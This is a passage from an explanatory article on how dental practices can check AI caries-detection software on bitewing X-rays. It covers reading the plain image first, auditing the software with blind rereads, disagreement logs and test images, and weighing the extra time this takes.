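With the software in the Amsterdam study, which missed nearly half of the decay, the chance of decay would fall only to about 31%. Both figures are probably too low for a faint shadow, because Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues note that their software found fewer of the subtle early lesions than people did, and a missing mark is weaker evidence when the software often misses that kind of lesion. A one-in-five chance of decay is a good reason to examine the tooth, but not to drill. If the examination is inconclusive, the dentist records a lesion to watch and compares it with the next bitewing.

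The dentist then decides on treatment by asking how deep the decay is and whether it is growing. Whether the software marked it is no longer relevant. The Berlin dentists chose more invasive treatment when they had AI, and RCDSO warns that diagnostic tools can suggest treatment that isn't necessary. Canadian health insurers raised the same concern when the regulator consulted them, Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence in dentistry guidance underlines need for transparency* reports. They want dentists to validate the diagnosis and the treatment plan before going ahead. (Insurers also save money when dentists treat less.)

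The patient sees the software's marks last, when the dentist can explain why the outlined molar needs no treatment. But the patient should hear about the software earlier. RCDSO advises dentists to inform patients before using a tool that directly affects their care and, where possible, to accommodate those who want little or no AI. The dentist can tell patients about the software in one sentence at the start of the appointment, without showing any marks.

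Perry and colleagues recommend recording the software's name, version and findings, how the dentist interpreted them, and whether the dentist agreed. This is sensible, but if the dentist records all of this after seeing the marks, nobody can later tell whether the dentist agreed with the software or deferred to it, so the record also needs the findings from step 2.

### Where to look twice when time is short

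A dentist running late won't check every surface twice. RCDSO suggests matching the amount of oversight to the risk to the patient, and three kinds of case seem to warrant the extra time.

Before any irreversible treatment, such as drilling, the dentist should check the system's mark against the X-ray and the tooth, even if nine marks in ten are right.

Unmarked teeth in patients with a lot of decay also deserve a second look. At Overjet's measured accuracy, about one unmarked surface in 14 has decay if 25% of all surfaces do, compared with one in 210 if only 2% do. In the Amsterdam study, where 41% of surfaces were decayed and the software was less sensitive, about one unmarked surface in four had decay. A dentist with five spare minutes will therefore find more decay by rechecking a patient who keeps getting new cavities than by dividing the time equally among the day's patients. Within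 one mouth, the dentist should start with surfaces beside old fillings, because Overjet's software missed more decay there.

The last kind is a poor image. When the Amsterdam readers were unsure, they often mentioned image quality, overlapping teeth and the lack of clinical information. Overjet's software usually marks nothing where teeth overlap heavily, so the dentist should treat those surfaces as unread and examine the teeth or consider another X-ray.

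RCDSO asks dentists to review all of an AI's outputs for accuracy and completeness before acting on them. A dentist in a hurry can easily check the marks for accuracy but forget to check the unmarked surfaces for missed problems. Yet in the earlier example of 10,000 surfaces, 234 of the software's 315 errors were on surfaces it had left unmarked.

### An audit for a small practice

A practice can't infer its software's accuracy from published averages. Perry and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI had an average sensitivity of 94% for decay between teeth. Sensitivity was 55% for the product in the Amsterdam study and 73% for the one in *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs*. Perry's group also points out that manufacturers sponsored most of the published research on the performance of FDA-cleared dental products.

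Practices that want a formal method can use the American Dental Association's Technical Report No. 1109, which gives clinicians standard ways to evaluate software that analyses dental images. A small practice could manage with a simpler audit that combines rereading, a log and test images.

In a **blind reread**, someone other than the original dentist rereads a random sample of surfaces that the software left unmarked, without seeing the software's output or the patient's chart. The sample should also include some marked surfaces, because a reader who expects to find nothing will probably miss more. A solo dentist could exchange anonymised images with another practice.

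Suppose the reader finds no decay on 100 unmarked surfaces. If the true share with decay is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the practice can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n surfaces without a miss is roughly 3/n, or about 1% for 300 surfaces.

These limits are less reassuring when converted into sensitivity. The table shows the conversion for two practices, assuming the software has a specificity of 99.1%.

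| Unmarked surfaces reread, none with decay | Upper limit on decay among unmarked surfaces | Lowest plausible sensitivity if 10% of surfaces have decay | Lowest plausible sensitivity if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 73% | 0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 91% | 51% |

In a practice where 2% of surfaces have decay, software that finds none of it could still show no misses in a sample of 100 surfaces. A sample of 300 with no misses would not show that the software finds much more than half of the decay. Where decay is more common, a sample of 300 is useful. There, software with Overjet's sensitivity would show no misses in 100 surfaces about one time in 13, but in 300 surfaces less than one time in 2,000.

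The calculation assumes that the reader finds all the decay. The general dentists in Amsterdam found 72% of it unaided, and at that rate the limit for 300 surfaces rises from 1.0% to about 1.4%. The calculation also assumes that the surfaces are independent. Decay clusters in some mouths, so 300 surfaces from 20 patients provide less information than three surfaces from each of 100 patients.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. The Amsterdam dentists wrongly saw decay on 8% of healthy surfaces when they worked unaided. At that rate, a reader would report about 24 lesions among 300 healthy surfaces, so a sample with no reported lesions is unlikely even if the software has missed nothing. The practice needs a second dentist to check each reported lesion against later X-rays or the tooth, and should count only the confirmed ones. If three were confirmed among 300, the rate would be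 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

The patient's chart then shows how many of the confirmed lesions the original dentist found without the software. The rest, which both the dentist and the software missed, matter most.

**A log of disagreements** records, for each one, the surface, the dentist's first finding, the software's output and version, the final decision and the evidence that settled it. RCDSO recommends using the software's audit trail where there is one, and reviewing significant errors. The practice should start a new count after a software update, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

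Mehrabanian suspects that clinicians feel fully responsible when they overrule a correct AI, but blame the system when both are wrong. Requiring a reason in the log only when the dentist rejects a mark makes this imbalance worse. The dentist should also have to enter a short reason when changing a first finding to match the software.

**Test images** are bitewings with known answers on which the software is wrong. Some will come from the log over time, such as a film where the software missed a lesion that a dentist later opened and confirmed. The set should include both missed decay and false marks, and the dentist shouldn't know which images are tests.

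A small sample can reveal a large drop in checking but not a modest one. For example, a dentist who finds 12 of 20 unmarked lesions has a detection rate of 60%, with a confidence interval of 36% to 81%. To show that the software caused a drop, the dentist would also have to read comparable images without it.

### Why agreement with the AI says little about vigilance

The easiest figure for a practice to collect is how often its dentists agree with the software. Suppose a careful dentist reads the 10,000 surfaces from the earlier example, where the software is right 9,685 times and wrong 315 times.

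| | Dentist agrees | Dentist disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (9,685) | 9,585 correct outputs accepted | 100 correct outputs rejected |
| AI wrong (315) | 115 errors let through | 200 errors caught |

This careful dentist and an inattentive one who disagrees with 300 outputs at random both agree with the software 97% of the time. But the careful dentist catches 63% of the software's errors and rejects 1% of its correct outputs, while the inattentive one rejects 3% of each.

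The agreement rate depends mostly on how accurate the software is, because almost all the surfaces are in the top row. Setting a target for the rate would do harm, because a dentist could reach a high target by accepting everything and a low one by dismissing correct marks. The rate is useful only as a warning sign. Software this accurate would make about nine errors in 300 surfaces, so a dentist who has agreed with all 300 has probably accepted some errors.

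The practice should track the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs rejected. It should also separate false marks from missed decay when counting errors. A dentist who dismissed every false mark but never found an unmarked lesion would catch 81 of the 315 errors (26%), but that overall rate would not show that the dentist caught none of the missed decay.

To fill in the table, a practice has to know when the software was right. The log covers the right-hand column, since it records every disagreement and the evidence that resolved it. It can't show errors the dentist didn't catch, so the audit also needs rereading and test images. The findings from step 2 also let the practice count how often a dentist abandoned a correct answer after seeing the marks.

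### What the checking costs

Castner and colleagues provide the best estimate of the extra time, because the Berlin dentists read the plain image before switching on the AI. Their median time per bitewing was 22 seconds longer with AI available, though this could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a practice that takes four bitewings from each of ten patients a day would spend about 15 extra minutes, plus a little more for calling out the first findings.

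The workflow probably takes longer than showing the marks from the start. In the Amsterdam study, readers had the marks throughout their second session and took 12.3 minutes less over 25 bitewings, or about 30 seconds less for each. Some of that may be practice, since they had read the same images before. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that trusting the unmarked surfaces also saved time. If so, part of the saving came from the reduced checking that the workflow is meant to prevent.

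The audit adds less time. At the Berlin dentists' unaided pace of 87 seconds per image, rereading one bitewing from each of 100 patients would take just under two and a half hours, or less if the reader checks only three surfaces per image. Resolving the disputed surfaces might take another hour.

Whether the extra time each day is worthwhile depends on how much decay there is to find. AI raised the Berlin dentists' sensitivity by 9 percentage points, and the Amsterdam bitewings had about 15 surfaces each. If 10% of surfaces have decay, dentists would find one extra lesion in every seven or eight bitewings, and each extra lesion would take just under three minutes to find. If 2% do, they would find one in every 37 bitewings, and each would take nearly 14 minutes. Most of the extra lesions found in Berlin were in the enamel and would not usually need drilling.

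Economic models support the same conclusion. *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening*, a 2026 review, found that three of four studies favoured AI. In the most favourable, patients kept a tooth for 64 years at a cost of €298 with AI, and for 62 years at €322 without it. In another, the advantage depended on fairly small differences in the AI's fee and in the treatment that followed diagnosis. In the third, *Artificial Intelligence for Caries Detection* (Schwendicke, Cejudo Grano de Oro and colleagues, 2022), patients' risk of decay affected the economics more than greater certainty about the AI's cost or accuracy would. Schwendicke, who co-founded the company behind dentalXrai Pro, led two of the three favourable studies.

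The workflow is therefore hard to justify for patients with very little decay, and a dentist might reasonably read their bitewings without the software. The same is true for experienced dentists whose software finds less than they do, as in Amsterdam. Reading the images without the software first might have prevented the loss of sensitivity there, but the possible gain is small when the software is so much less sensitive than its users. A practice where dentists drill early lesions as soon as they find them should change that habit before buying anything that finds more of them.

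This workflow also isn't worth attempting with software that can't hide its marks, because then nobody can read the plain image first, or with software that can't keep a record of them, because then nobody can run the audit. RCDSO's *Assessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, a checklist for dentists considering a product, includes the ability to track when AI has been used. If the answer to any item is no, the regulator advises dentists to pause, ask the supplier, and not use the product until they are satisfied that it is safe and effective.
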